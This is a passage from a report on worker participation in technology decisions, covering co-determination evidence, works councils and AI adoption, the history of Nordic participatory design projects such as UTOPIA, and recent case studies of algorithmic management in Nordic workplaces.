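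Employers can point to some contrary results. Of 30 older studies of worker board seats in Germany, nine found that the seats harmed company performance, ten found a benefit and eleven found no effect. A 2004 study found lower stock market values at German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers fill half the seats and shareholders have the casting vote. But several studies have found no sign that companies stop hiring just short of 2,000 employees, as many should if those seats cost owners so much.

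Jäger and colleagues also compared whole countries before and after ten co-determination reforms since the 1960s. They found no effect on wage growth, productivity growth, investment or inequality. They warn that these estimates are imprecise and most of the reforms extended rights that workers already had in some form. The results may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of introducing such rights in the United States.

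The damage that opponents of co-determination predicted has not appeared, but workers have also gained little from it. Both are probably true because most of these rights give workers little power and do not let them block investments. Fewer than 5% of Finnish employee board members believe they can affect company strategy, 15% believe they can affect wages, and 30% believe they can improve working conditions.

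This also means that the hold-up theory has not had a fair test. The strongest rights, such as those of German works councils and of workers on the boards of German steel companies, have the least causal evidence about their effects. An American employer could accept every result in the table and still object to giving a union a veto over AI, but the theory would be a weaker argument against a duty to consult.

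Rights exercised in the workplace seem to matter more than board seats for everyday conditions. In Levinson's surveys, 96% of Swedish managing directors said that union representatives had a large or very large influence on working conditions. That influence might not show up in wages or investment. If nurses persuaded a hospital to change how its software distributes night shifts, their lives might improve considerably even if pay and profits stayed the same. The economic studies did not measure whether participation changed the design of a system.

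Few American employers try participation, even though it appears to do companies little harm, partly because the ban on employer-dominated labour organisations makes some arrangements legally risky. Economists offer other reasons. Sharing decisions might make a company more productive but still leave its owners with less, if workers gained a larger share of the proceeds. A company that adopted participation on its own might also alarm investors, or lose its best-paid staff to rivals if pay became more equal. Under a rule covering all companies, its competitors would face the same pressures.

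### Whether involving workers changes AI adoption

There is much less research on AI itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils that runs until September 2028, describes the influence of worker voice on AI as "largely unstudied". None of the recent studies below is a randomised experiment.

The most careful study, *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), examines German workplaces that first installed robots between 2015 and 2018. It matches workers there with similar workers elsewhere in the same industry and occupation, and compares what happened to the two groups. It does this separately for workplaces with and without a works council, and uses the difference between the two results to estimate how councils alter the effects of automation.

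Production workers with a works council were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs when employers introduced robots. For comparison, Böckler Impuls (2025), the bulletin of a union-linked foundation, reports that on average 12% of workers had left within three years. Older workers and those in routine manual jobs also earned about 3.5% more with a council, mainly because they avoided pay cuts. The job retention advantage disappeared where replacement staff were hard to find, since employers there had their own reasons to keep people.

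Works councils did not reduce the use of robots. Companies with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of their workers in training was also already about 5 percentage points higher than at other companies, and the gap widened to about 15 points around the time the robots arrived. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that when dismissals are difficult, managers pass over machines that would replace many workers for a small gain.

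This is the best evidence that worker representation can affect which technology a company buys. It does not show that workers chose the robots or helped to design them, because a cost-conscious manager might have made the same choice alone. Workplaces with councils may also differ from those without in ways that matching cannot remove. In 2015, 89% of workers at the largest German workplaces had a council, compared with 9% at small ones. A robot also changes less after purchase than an AI system that receives regular updates.

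The evidence on AI is correlational. In *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, Krzywdzinski used the first wave of the German company survey and found that employees accepted AI more readily where managers cooperated with the works council. Brenscheidt gives this as a reason to involve councils early. That is probably sound advice, but acceptance may be higher in these companies because they treat their staff well in general, or because their AI projects threaten fewer jobs.

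All the companies in the survey had works councils, and the share using AI still rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, so councils do not prevent rapid adoption. Growth was slower in most departments among the 160 companies that took part in both years, which suggests that a change in the sample explains part of the rise. Because the survey did not cover companies without councils, it cannot show whether councils slowed adoption, but the study by Domadenik Muren and Končan contains no sign that they did.

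A 2026 study by Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong links co-determination to AI projects that did not aim to cut staff. Böckler Impuls (2026) presents this as a sign of workers' positive influence, although the research director of the Böckler foundation's economic institute calls the findings a snapshot. Employers who want to cut jobs may also avoid works councils, in which case the councils would not be the cause.

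### What American workers want, and consultation without a union

American workers want more say over technology than they have. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports on a national survey of more than 18,000 workers. In it, 37% said they had some or a lot of influence over the adoption of new technology at work, while 71% thought they and their co-workers should have it. For 55%, their influence was less than they thought it should be. That share was 69% for pay and benefits and 48% for working conditions.

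Most of them were not asking for control. Only 29% thought workers should have "a lot of" influence, and 42% chose "some". Regular consultation might satisfy many of these people, although the survey did not cover whether they would prefer it through a union. Among workers whose employers use technology to monitor them a lot, 61% wanted more influence, compared with 45% of workers without such monitoring.

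Among employees with a lot of influence over technology, 58% were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24% of those with none. Gallup suggests that employers could raise satisfaction by involving staff, but senior employees tend to have both more influence and better jobs, so the difference does not show how much consultation would raise satisfaction.

An employer can quickly consult staff directly through surveys, trials or conversations, and can reach employees whom a union representative might overlook. Kenworthy concludes from earlier studies that direct participation tends to raise productivity, commitment and satisfaction. Direct participation is also common in Europe. In a 2019 survey there, about 65% of managers at workplaces without representatives said that employees had a moderate or great influence on decisions about working conditions. At workplaces with representatives,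 only 45% of managers said the representatives had that much influence. Jäger and colleagues caution that managers with experience of formal representation may set a higher standard for what counts as influence.

Direct consultation works best when managers and staff want the same thing. If scheduling software keeps assigning people to shifts they cannot work, both sides gain from fixing it. Consultation works less well when the software saves money by making people work harder. Employees may then fear that criticism will harm their careers, and they have no independent adviser to check what management tells them. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025), a report by an organisation that campaigns for worker influence over technology, says that many workers cannot take time off to attend meetings. It also warns of "participation washing", in which an employer uses a token consultation to justify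 a system that harms the people it consulted.

An employer's motive also affects what it asks workers. Whitbread advises companies to assess how AI will affect jobs and to communicate openly, largely to protect their reputation and avoid disputes. A company following this advice might discover that its call-scoring software penalises agents who take difficult calls, and fix the software. But it could also protect its reputation and avoid disputes by explaining the software better instead of fixing it.

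Without a union, consultation also depends on managers' continued interest. Jäger and colleagues note that earlier American experiments with worker participation ended when management turned against them and no union resisted.

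## The sceptical view: Nordic workers rarely shaped the technology itself

The legal, power and management explanations all assume that Nordic workers have had a good deal of influence over technology. Their reputation for it comes largely from a few research projects between 1971 and 1986, in which computer scientists worked with trade unions. These projects helped to create participatory design, in which the future users of a system help to design it. But Kraft and Bansler (1992) examined what became of the projects in *The Collective Resource Approach* and concluded that ordinary Nordic workplaces had hardly changed.

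### The Iron and Metal Workers' project

Kristen Nygaard was research director at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo and had designed the programming language Simula with Ole-Johan Dahl. In 1967 a trade union school asked him to lecture on modern technology. He worried that only owners and employers would benefit from tools like his, and began lecturing to local unions as well. Many of these unions were facing their first numerically controlled machines, which follow programmed instructions, and wanted advice from their national union.

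In 1970 the congress of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. It was the first union to apply for a public research grant for a project of this kind. According to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009), the committee handling the application met on the premises of the engineering employers' association. The association distrusted the "radical researchers" at the computing centre and tried to move the project to a technical university in Trondheim. The union's leadership resisted, and the project began at the centre in January 1971.

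Four local unions took part, at a hydraulics company in Brattvåg, an arms factory in Kongsberg, an electrical company in Oslo and a bicycle factory in Sandnes. Researchers were originally going to study the planning and control systems that engineering companies were about to install. Within months Nygaard noticed that shop stewards could not see how to use this work, and he feared that they would not read the reports.

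In the autumn the steering committee took the unusual step of defining a research result as any national or local union action, supported by the project, that aimed to give members more influence over data processing and control systems at work. A report was useful only if it led to such action.

The researchers then wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing for union members, finishing it by May 1972. That summer the local unions started investigating their own workplaces, with help from outside experts and company staff. The Kongsberg union evaluated a new control system, the Sandnes union examined the planning of a new production building, and the Brattvåg union wrote an action programme on company policy. By the spring of 1973 about 120 people had helped produce eight reports.

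Some of the criticism concerned design details. *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) gives examples from one of the factories. The project there showed that a new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime. The system's terminals let workers enter data but not look up the state of production, and operators could not program the factory's new machine tools on the shop floor. A union that knew this could argue with management on equal terms, but neither the factory nor its suppliers had to correct the faults.

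### From a tyre factory to the data agreement of 1975

The project's largest effect came through bargaining. Management at Viking-Askim, a tyre manufacturer, wanted a new data system to control production, and the local union asked Nygaard to help in the discussions. The discussions led to what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which entitled employees to information about data systems and a role in designing, introducing and using them. Elgsaas and Hegna date the agreement to 1974, while *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) dates it to 1973.

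In 1975 LO and the employers' federation NAF, a forerunner of NHO, signed a national framework agreement on data systems. The government and the public-sector unions signed a similar one. Norway's present technology agreement developed from the agreement between LO and NAF, which was also the background to the provision on designing systems in the new Working Environment Act.

It is unclear how much of this resulted from Nygaard's project. Elgsaas and Hegna call the agreement and the provision direct results of it, but Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace the Act to an older programme of experiments that LO and NAF ran together in the 1960s. Employers hoped the experiments would bring efficiency, and the unions hoped for more influence. The two accounts may both be right, since the Act covered far more than computers. The older programme could have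 built support for the reform as a whole, while Nygaard's project supplied the idea of applying it to data systems.

### DEMOS and DUE

Researchers in Sweden and Denmark soon copied the Norwegian approach. The researchers on DEMOS, a Swedish project that ran from 1975 to about 1980, assumed that workers and employers have a basic conflict of interest that no design method can resolve, so they proposed a procedure for negotiating over computers. The Danish project, DUE (1977 to 1980), aimed to build unions' own knowledge of computer systems and to influence how universities taught people to develop them.

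The Swedish project was based at the Swedish Center for Working Life, a research institute of a kind American unions have never had. Parliament decided to set it up in June 1976, in conjunction with the Co-Determination Act, to bring academics and unions together. A tax on employers' wage bills paid for it.

The researchers concluded from these projects that unions needed more than good negotiators if every product on the market suited management. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, quotes a 1980 research programme that describes existing technology as increasingly "an insurmountable barrier" to union demands for meaningful work. The programme proposed that unions develop an alternative themselves, and the UTOPIA project followed.

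### UTOPIA's laboratory

UTOPIA's researchers chose newspaper production, where computers were taking over the work of typographers and other skilled printers. In Britain and the United States the whole trade seemed likely to disappear, and unions there mostly resisted the machines. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union hoped to keep its members' jobs by helping to design the machines.

The UTOPIA project, whose name is a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from the perspective of skilled work, ran from 1981 to 1986. Most of the money came from the Center for Working Life and Sweden's National Board for Technical Development. The researchers worked at the Center, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University in Denmark. According to Lundin, the unions involved represented about 120,000 workers in the five Nordic countries, but only about fifteen people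 took part in the project. Five of them came from the graphic workers' union.

The team set up a "technology laboratory" at the Center for Working Life. It first tried to describe page make-up and image processing with conventional system descriptions, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers to discuss, so it built mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and other members of the project, describes wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. Sequences of slides showed what might appear on the screen at each step of a task, such as cropping a picture. A box of waxed cards was used to try out different ways of dividing the work, and a real graphic workstation displayed prototypes.

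With this equipment the graphic workers could lay out a page on a system that did not exist yet, and decide what they needed from it by doing the job. They did not have to put their skills into words, which experienced people often find difficult. They did this before desktop laser printers, and screens that show a page as it will look in print, became widely known around 1984.

In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which set out what workers should demand of new technology and of how employers organised work around it. Unions used the specifications in collective bargaining and local negotiations, so they were useful whether or not anyone built the system.

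### What became of the product

UTOPIA's researchers supplied requirements for the Text and Image Processing System (TIPS) but did not plan to manufacture anything. Their commercial partner Liber, a state-owned Swedish publishing company that also supplied computer systems, led the $10 million project to develop TIPS.

The first trial was at *Aftonbladet*, a Social Democratic newspaper in Stockholm. Under the agreement with Liber, members of UTOPIA were to take part in the installation, help define how staff would work with the system, and recommend training. Kraft and Bansler report that *Aftonbladet*'s managers refused to cooperate and that the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. The newspaper bought the technology but dropped the new way of working.

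Accounts differ on what happened next. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that Liber ran short of capital before it finished a commercial product, and that no one used the application. Bødker and colleagues, however, describe a pilot of the image system in real production at *Aftonbladet*. Most likely the newspaper used part of the system for a time, and the complete product never went on sale.

The graphic workers had therefore shaped a system, which is more than most workers have done. But Liber decided whether to continue the product, and *Aftonbladet*'s managers decided how people would work with it. Sweden's Co-Determination Act gave the graphic workers no power to overrule either.

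The journalists' opposition points to another weakness in UTOPIA, which Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue served one well-organised craft at the expense of other staff. Newspapers also employed perforator typists, mostly women, who keyed in text that journalists had already typed. One study connected with the project discussed how these typists might take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of this idea in the work agreements the project approved.

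Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in Britain and the United States. TIPS can hardly be the reason, because it never reached the market. The strength of the Swedish unions is a more likely cause, and the 1983 requirements may have helped.

The smaller Florence project (1984 to 1987) ended better. Bjerknes, Bratteteig and other Norwegian researchers worked with nurses on hospital wards, and included doctors and nursing assistants in the project group. They built two prototypes and then a pilot system, which the ward kept using after the project formally ended. The system would have been more useful if it had exchanged information with the hospital's other computers, but that would have required decisions well above ward level.

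### Kraft and Bansler's case

Philip Kraft, an American sociologist, and Jørgen Bansler, a Danish computer scientist, criticised the "collective resource approach" at a conference on participatory design in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 1992. This was the project researchers' name for the strategy behind the union projects. Under this strategy, a local union builds its own expertise and takes the initiative on technology instead of reacting to management's plans. If its members join a company's project group, the union also sets up its own parallel group, with outside experts if necessary, because its representatives may otherwise become management's "hostages".

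Kraft and Bansler concluded that workers and unions had not accepted the strategy and that it had not affected daily practice in any major way. They relied heavily on Danish researchers who had studied workplaces firsthand. Clausen and Langaa Jensen found that local unions rarely had the time or knowledge the strategy demanded, and that union officials gave technology a low priority. Often one or two enthusiasts kept the work going. Employees joined projects after management had made the important decisions, and in many companies it was hard to pinpoint when anyone made a decision.

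In four case studies, Clausen and Lorentzen found that Danish local unions were mostly defensive. The unions tried to stop or slow new technology, worried almost exclusively about job numbers, and felt powerless because they could do little about them.

Kraft and Bansler argue that national unions avoided the strategy for good reasons. The unions could not veto a new system or strike over it, so they had learned to exert influence informally, through joint committees and close relations with employers' associations. Local unions with their own experts and counter-proposals might upset those relations. UTOPIA's project leader, Pelle Ehn, described a similar problem in a 1985 interview. He said support from the Swedish confederation LO was lukewarm because it had changed its policy towards the end of DEMOS and begun to criticise the researchers.

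The power explanation does not easily account for this. Swedish unions were stronger than ever in the early 1980s, according to Bødker and colleagues, and UTOPIA had public money, a state-owned supplier and a sympathetic newspaper. If workers could not change how *Aftonbladet* used a system they had helped to design, they were unlikely to do better elsewhere. Most Nordic unions, like the American car workers' union that signed the Treaty of Detroit, were strong but had other priorities.

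The argument is weakest where it generalises beyond Denmark. The detailed evidence comes mainly from there, and Kraft and Bansler extend it to Sweden and Norway partly on the ground that the Scandinavian systems all follow the Danish model in most essentials. But the systems differed on technology. By Kraft and Bansler's own account, the Danish agreement only required employers to notify employees and hear their responses, whereas Norwegian law had entitled employees to take part in designing systems since 1977. One would therefore expect workers to have had the least influence over design in Denmark.

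Kraft and Bansler thought the approach suited the United States even less. About 15% of American workers then belonged to unions, and fewer than 0.5% of programmers and systems analysts did. Employers faced almost no legal pressure to cooperate with workers and controlled nearly all job training. American unions had also declined to bargain over participation and power-sharing. Managers already used words such as "empowerment" and "team work", but for arrangements they had designed to get more work out of fewer people.

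### Kyng's reply and what counts as success

The *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems* reprinted the paper in 1994 with a reply, *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism*, by Morten Kyng, one of the Danish researchers behind DUE and the collective resource approach. By his opponents' account, Kyng mainly argued that Kraft and Bansler had misrepresented the researchers, offered opinions without evidence and ignored how the approach had changed since the 1970s. Kyng also denied that the researchers had been naive, and quoted a text he and Ehn had published in 1987, which acknowledged that a local union "cannot really compete with management".

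In their rejoinder, *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*, Bansler and Kraft (1994) answer that the evidence came from Danish researchers and from their own long study of how Danish workplaces introduced technology. On naivety, they point out that the 1987 text also called the strategy "workable and most useful" in practice. They regard the admission about resources as a ritual disclaimer, which seems harsh, because a strategy can be useful to a union that is still much weaker than management.

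Bansler and Kraft conceded one error. They had written that the national unions and employers' organisations paid for the early projects and cut the funding when they saw that it was financing a challenge to their own system. In fact, governments had made the grants under union influence, as Kyng had explained in a 1985 interview. Denmark's Council of Technology did not want to fund a project with the labour movement, but it gave way because a Social Democratic government was in office and people from the Danish LO told it unofficially that its membership would change if it refused. Nygaard remembered similar pressure on the Norwegian research council. Nordic unions had enough political influence to get research on workers' technology funded, but getting employers to use the results was much harder.

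Both sides agreed that the approach had changed but disagreed about whether the change was progress. In *Design at Work* (1991), Kyng and the American researcher Joan Greenbaum treated cooperation between designers and users as a first step towards democracy at work, by which they meant more choices for workers and ways of working that let more people be heard. Bansler and Kraft replied that better tools for a few privileged workers do not address the main questions of power, such as how fast people have to work and who keeps a job. They complained that researchers had turned from power to design methods and user interfaces while still talking about democracy.

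Suppose typographers help design a layout program that is pleasant to use and makes good use of their skills, and a year later the newspaper dismisses half of them. Kyng and Greenbaum would still think the design work had achieved something, because the typographers had a voice in it and those who remain have a better tool, while Bansler and Kraft would think it had changed nothing important.

How successful the projects appear also depends on whether they are judged by agreements or by systems. Kraft and Bansler discuss agreements mainly as obstacles, because the agreements confirmed the employer's right to decide. Bjerknes and Bratteteig count them as an achievement, since the early projects contributed to laws and agreements that still governed the use of computers at work in 1995. The Norwegian metalworkers' project did extremely well at securing rights. A right that one local union had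 negotiated at a tyre factory became the basis of a national agreement within about two years. The only recorded systems in use were a pilot at a newspaper and another on a hospital ward, though local unions may have obtained others without researchers there to record them.

Neither measure covers what happened in between, when workers tried to use their new rights. The Danish studies are the best evidence on that, and they suggest that most employees took part too late to affect the design. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, were less critical than Kraft and Bansler. They thought user participation had "a limited effect" on democracy in working life, although it may have given workers more control over their own jobs.

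### How participatory design reached the United States

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Nygaard, Ehn and other researchers toured American universities and union halls. Many Americans heard for the first time that Scandinavian unions had the right to be consulted about new machinery and were even helping to design it. Enthusiastic reports followed. In *NowHere*, Ehn quotes a 1985 editorial on UTOPIA in MIT's technology magazine that ended with the words "Today Scandinavia, tomorrow, perhaps, the rest of the world."

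Some American designers liked the approach but doubted that it would work in the United States, where unions were so weak. Greenbaum and Kyng answered in *Design at Work* that strong unions might be only partly helpful, because established unions are sometimes "stuck in their ways". They saw American companies' interest in teamwork as an opportunity, and thought the time had come for "mixing and matching" Scandinavian traditions with American projects. Bansler and Kraft read this as more or less a final rejection of unions as the basis for participation. They predicted that American managers would adopt only the techniques they found useful.

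The techniques spread easily because they don't depend on any particular labour law. A software company in California can build a cardboard mock-up and ask six nurses to try it, and may well produce better software as a result. Even Bansler and Kraft accepted that the methods might lead to better systems and more interesting work for designers.

But without a union, the company would choose the nurses, set the problem and own the results. In the metalworkers' project, the union applied for the funding, its leader chaired the steering committee, and a result counted only if it led to union action.

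Bansler and Kraft illustrate the difference with an exchange at a conference in Vienna. A speaker described a Californian technology company whose employees had used its electronic bulletin board to criticise personnel policies, until managers shut it down. When the Europeans in the audience asked where the unions and the works council had been, the Americans replied, "what unions? what works council?"

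Participatory design was becoming less political in the Nordic countries too, so weak American unions do not fully explain the change. After UTOPIA, some Nordic researchers worked with a branch of Denmark's labour inspection service and advised both managers and staff. Bødker and colleagues admit that they sometimes paid too little attention to their collaborators' position in the wider organisation, and that a friendly atmosphere can hide questions of power until a real conflict arises. By 2000 they said they had become "more of designers than of politicians".

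Politics remained part of the research. *Participatory Design* (Kensing and Blomberg, 1998) treats the politics of design as one of the field's three main issues. But politics had much less effect on how companies worked. Involving users early became a standard to which most developers "pay at least lip service", as Bødker and colleagues put it.

### Bødker and Kyng's self-criticism

Twenty-four years after replying to Kraft and Bansler, Kyng conceded much of their case in an assessment written with Susanne Bødker, another UTOPIA veteran. Bødker and Kyng write that the design methods survived, but researchers largely forgot about working with strong partners such as unions and about strategies that would let those partners influence technology for their own ends. Because UTOPIA failed to put a real alternative on the market, local unions still had very little to choose from. Unions came to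 treat computers as an issue like wages or working hours, and paid little attention to what other technology might be possible.

Bødker and Kyng are just as critical of current participatory design. They argue that too many projects improve a product that users will like without changing anything important in their lives. Researchers set up a pleasant collaboration but give little thought to what happens when it ends. They also set low technological ambitions, avoid conflict, and reduce politics to how a researcher should behave towards the participants. Users may come to see participation as one more chore. Bødker and Kyng want researchers to act as activists again, form alliances with organisations that can keep a project going, and test working systems in real use.

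Bødker and Kyng still differ from Kraft and Bansler over the cause. They say the political side of the field faded as the unions grew weaker, which would fit the power explanation, while Kraft and Bansler blame the unions' reluctance to challenge employers. The order of events favours Kraft and Bansler on the early failures, because *Aftonbladet* rejected UTOPIA's ideas before Swedish unions lost much of their strength. The unions' later decline probably made a revival harder.

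The unions got some of what they had asked for after they had weakened. Bødker and colleagues report that by 2000, Swedish companies had strong support from top management and had reorganised production much as unions and workers had proposed in the early 1980s. Work had become more rewarding and productivity had risen. Managers had evidently decided that skilled, involved employees were good for business.

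Bødker and Kyng name one important exception to the unions' lack of interest in alternative technology. The Swedish confederation TCO began certifying computer screens and other equipment that met its standards. Manufacturers found that the label helped sales, and by 2000 more than 100 million people worldwide were using certified equipment, most of them unaware that a Swedish union organisation was behind the label. TCO had changed the product for American as well as Swedish office workers without negotiating with employers. Scheduling or monitoring software would be harder to certify than a screen, because its effects depend heavily on how each employer sets it up.

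## Whether Nordic rights give workers influence over AI today

Most of the evidence for the sceptical view is more than thirty years old, and software now directs far more Nordic work than it did then. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Algorithmic management is becoming more common in the Nordics* (2025) reports a survey of over 6,000 employees in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, in which three out of four said their workplace used at least one form of algorithmic management. If Nordic rights work as the legal explanation implies, unions should have influenced many of these systems before employers chose them. Recent case studies suggest this rarely happens, although workers have sometimes changed what a system records or asks.

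### Interviews in Finland, Norway and Sweden

The widest-ranging case studies come from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties. Its partners in the research included a joint committee of the Nordic labour movement. The researchers studied ordinary employers rather than gig-work platforms, in seven sectors:

- Finland: transport and logistics, and retail (10 interviews)
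- Sweden: transport, retail and warehousing (21 interviews)
- Norway: finance and journalism (16 interviews, two focus groups and two fieldwork visits).

Cox and Oosterwijk (2024), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, combined the results of case studies of systems such as route planners, shift schedulers, performance dashboards and headsets that tell warehouse staff which item to pick next. They found that in almost all the case studies, employers had sidelined employee representatives when deciding whether and how to introduce the systems.

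Most of the people interviewed had ties to a union. FEPS's *Algorithmic Management and Workplace Digitalisation in Finland* (2024), which presents its findings as preliminary, reports that all ten Finnish interviewees did. For the Swedish study, *Algorithmic Management* (2024), Håkansta, Lind and colleagues interviewed five full-time union employees and 16 workers, all but one of whom were also union representatives. These people are well placed to know whether an employer consulted anyone, but they may judge employers harshly, and the studies include little of management's view.

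The choice of interviewees could also make Nordic influence look greater than it is. Rights to negotiate should work best where an active union representative can use them, and many small workplaces don't have one. If representatives at unionised workplaces say that employers sidelined them, workers elsewhere have probably had even less say.

### How employers avoided early talks

Finnish employers must negotiate over essential changes to tasks and working methods, so workers' influence depends a lot on who decides whether a change is essential. Retail interviewees said managers often presented new technology as too small a change to need formal talks. When managers did discuss it, the meeting felt like a formality to interviewees because managers had already decided.

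FEPS warns that AI features added to familiar office software, such as Microsoft Teams, can escape negotiation too. The Finnish researchers propose requiring employers to involve worker representatives unless they can show that a technology poses no risk to workers. This would close the loophole, but it could require talks about many trivial purchases.

Two interviewees in Swedish retail said their employers had not told worker representatives about workplace technologies at all. If a union doesn't know about a system, it cannot claim damages for the employer's failure to hold talks about it.

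Swedish transport workers had a different problem, because their employer often did not control the system. Customers, such as municipalities that buy bus services, had a large say over the software and its data. Bus drivers were supposed to report problems only to their own managers, who had little opportunity or incentive to raise them with the customer. Many drivers had given up after earlier attempts to get involved failed. In retail, part-time and hourly staff kept quiet for fear of losing shifts.

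In Norway, the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. *Algorithmic Governance and Co-determination in Norway* (Kuldova and Rudningen, 2024) found that union representatives often did not know which systems their employer had or how managers used the data. They spent most of their time on pay, working hours, layoffs and disputes, much as Danish local unions did in the 1980s. Many also thought of software as a tool rather than a reorganisation of work. This makes it harder to use their right to discuss changes in working methods, because they have to recognise such a change before they can ask to discuss it.

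Some representatives trusted managers' judgement because they had no capacity to check it. One said of a supplier, "We hear only their version, their sales arguments." Managers often justified new systems as necessary for security or growth, so anyone who objected to a system seemed to oppose security or growth too.

Kuldova (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance, Power, and Social Dialogue in White-Collar Work in Norway*, calls this situation "negotiating the impossible". That is too bleak as a general description, since at least one Norwegian representative managed to change a system.

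### One staff survey at two Norwegian companies

The system was Winningtemp, software that replaces the annual staff survey with a short questionnaire every two weeks. Employees answer each question by choosing one of four faces, from very negative to very positive, with no neutral option. The supplier promises employers that the software will reduce staff stress, sick leave and turnover.

At one company, the union representative heard about the survey tool Winningtemp two weeks before its introduction and asked whether the company could make the questions more relevant to the workplace. The human resources department was afraid to change them because the supplier's consultant had said that the results would no longer be valid. When the representative criticised the questions at a presentation, a director accused them of trying to ruin things for the whole company. Staff then mostly chose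 happy faces to avoid trouble.

At the other company, a representative sat in the senior group responsible for introducing the software. The group removed some questions, reworded others and added its own. The representative also argued that managers should not treat a screen full of green results as the goal.

Both companies operated under Norwegian law and used the same product, so neither the law nor the product explains the difference. Kuldova and Rudningen attribute it to the strength of the unions and their relationship with management, which supports the power explanation. The comparison covers only two companies, though, and the second might simply have had more open-minded managers. Still, the case shows that a supplier's warning against changing a product need not be final. It also suggests that employers can lose out by refusing to listen to workers, because the first company collected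 happy faces that meant very little.

The representative at the second company changed the tool's questions, but after the company had chosen the product. There is no sign that anyone changed how Winningtemp turns answers into scores for managers.

### Finnish bus drivers and shop workers

A Finnish bus depot used a system that recorded how efficiently drivers drove. It used the data to run friendly competitions that suited the drivers and to help them improve, rather than to pressure them. The drivers enjoyed it. A transport worker at another company said that a similar tracking system had felt like "the employer was pressing the boot on us". The depot's drivers seem to have benefited from how their employer used the data rather than from any change to what the system recorded, since the interviews contain no mention of such a change.

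A Finnish retailer let staff help make the final decisions on shifts after predictive software had drafted them. A union representative described this as trying "collective intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and thought it helped the company keep its workers. Scheduling software had the opposite effect in Swedish retail, where it moved decisions from the shop to higher management. Local managers had to answer complaints about rosters they had no authority to change.

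Cox and Oosterwijk conclude from these contrasts that worker involvement is the most decisive factor in how a technology affects a workplace. Their cases make this plausible, but a few dozen interviews can't establish which factor matters most. An employer that trusts its staff may be more likely both to consult them and to use data with restraint, so the effects of trust could be mistaken for the effects of consultation.

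### A Danish manufacturer

*Algorithmic management and employee involvement* (Larsen, Ilsøe and Haldrup, 2023) provides Danish evidence from INCODING, an EU-funded project on algorithmic management. It draws on 38 interviews about two very different companies. One is a family-owned manufacturer with around 30,000 employees worldwide, where about three-quarters of the Danish skilled and unskilled workers belong to a union.

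When the manufacturer digitised its production lines, it could have recorded each worker's output. The workers opposed this, so management tied the data to machines instead. Local agreements now prohibit the company from linking the data to individual profiles. Workers also resisted a plan to put work apps on their company-paid phones, which they saw as an invasion of their private lives.

At some of the manufacturer's foreign sites, where national law allows it, managers have tried to track individual employees. This difference between countries is hard to explain by the company's general attitude to participation. The comparison cannot separate the effects of Danish law and Danish unions, but it is good evidence that together they can change what a system records.

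The manufacturer introduced smartwatches more gradually. The watches alert workers when a machine stops, so they don't have to keep checking its screen. Management first took the idea to the shop stewards, the health and safety representatives and the workers concerned. A few volunteers tested the watches and reported back. Wearing one was optional at first, partly because some workers found the alerts stressful, but the watches eventually spread throughout the company. Consultation clearly affected how and how quickly the watches were introduced, though it may not have affected the outcome.

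Most ideas for digital changes at the manufacturer came from the shop floor, and employees helped decide which pilot projects continued. They were involved earlier and more broadly than the FEPS interviewees described. However, top management chose the new company-wide administrative system, one of the manufacturer's largest recent investments, and employees were involved mainly through consultation and training while it was being introduced.

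Much of the discussion at the manufacturer was informal and took place outside the official committees. The legal explanation is consistent with this, because managers who know they must eventually consult the union have a reason to talk to it early. But decades of good relations might produce the same conversations without a legal duty. Even with these discussions, workers often did not know what data the company collected, and a planned committee discussion of how management used the data had not yet taken place.

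Managers helped the researchers find people to interview, so this case might show the company at its best, whereas the FEPS studies may show employers at their worst.

### Delivery couriers outside the Danish system

The other company was Wolt, a food delivery platform that treats its Danish couriers as self-employed. The couriers had no workplace representatives, and Danish rules on consulting employees did not apply to them. Wolt did not involve the couriers in developing the software that distributes orders and calculates pay. It replaced hourly minimum earnings with a fee for each task in 2019, and introduced a new formula based on distance in 2023. Some couriers said they then earned less for the same kind of order.

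Couriers protested and met management informally. The trade union 3F negotiated with Wolt over a collective agreement, but the talks had stalled by the time of the study, mainly over working time. Some couriers found bugs that let them combine orders and earn more, but Wolt often fixed these.

Several Danish authorities had ruled that Wolt's couriers were employees, and Wolt was contesting one of the rulings in court. Until such disputes are settled, couriers in Denmark may have little more formal say over an algorithm than non-union workers in the United States, even though Denmark has some of the world's strongest unions.

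### Limits that employers reportedly did not keep

*(Un)healthy algorithms?* (Lind, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026), a newer Swedish study, drew on 17 informants from employers' organisations and companies as well as unions and the labour inspectorate. It covers only logistics, and although it appeared in January 2026, the interviews date from 2022 and 2024.

In one case, an employer installed a dashboard camera in a driver's vehicle, supposedly for safety, and then used the data to justify dismissing the driver. The Transport Workers' Union objected that collecting such data was illegal. In later bargaining, it pushed for a rule allowing employers to collect and analyse data only for groups. A manager confirmed that tracking individuals was not allowed, but union representatives said it still happened.

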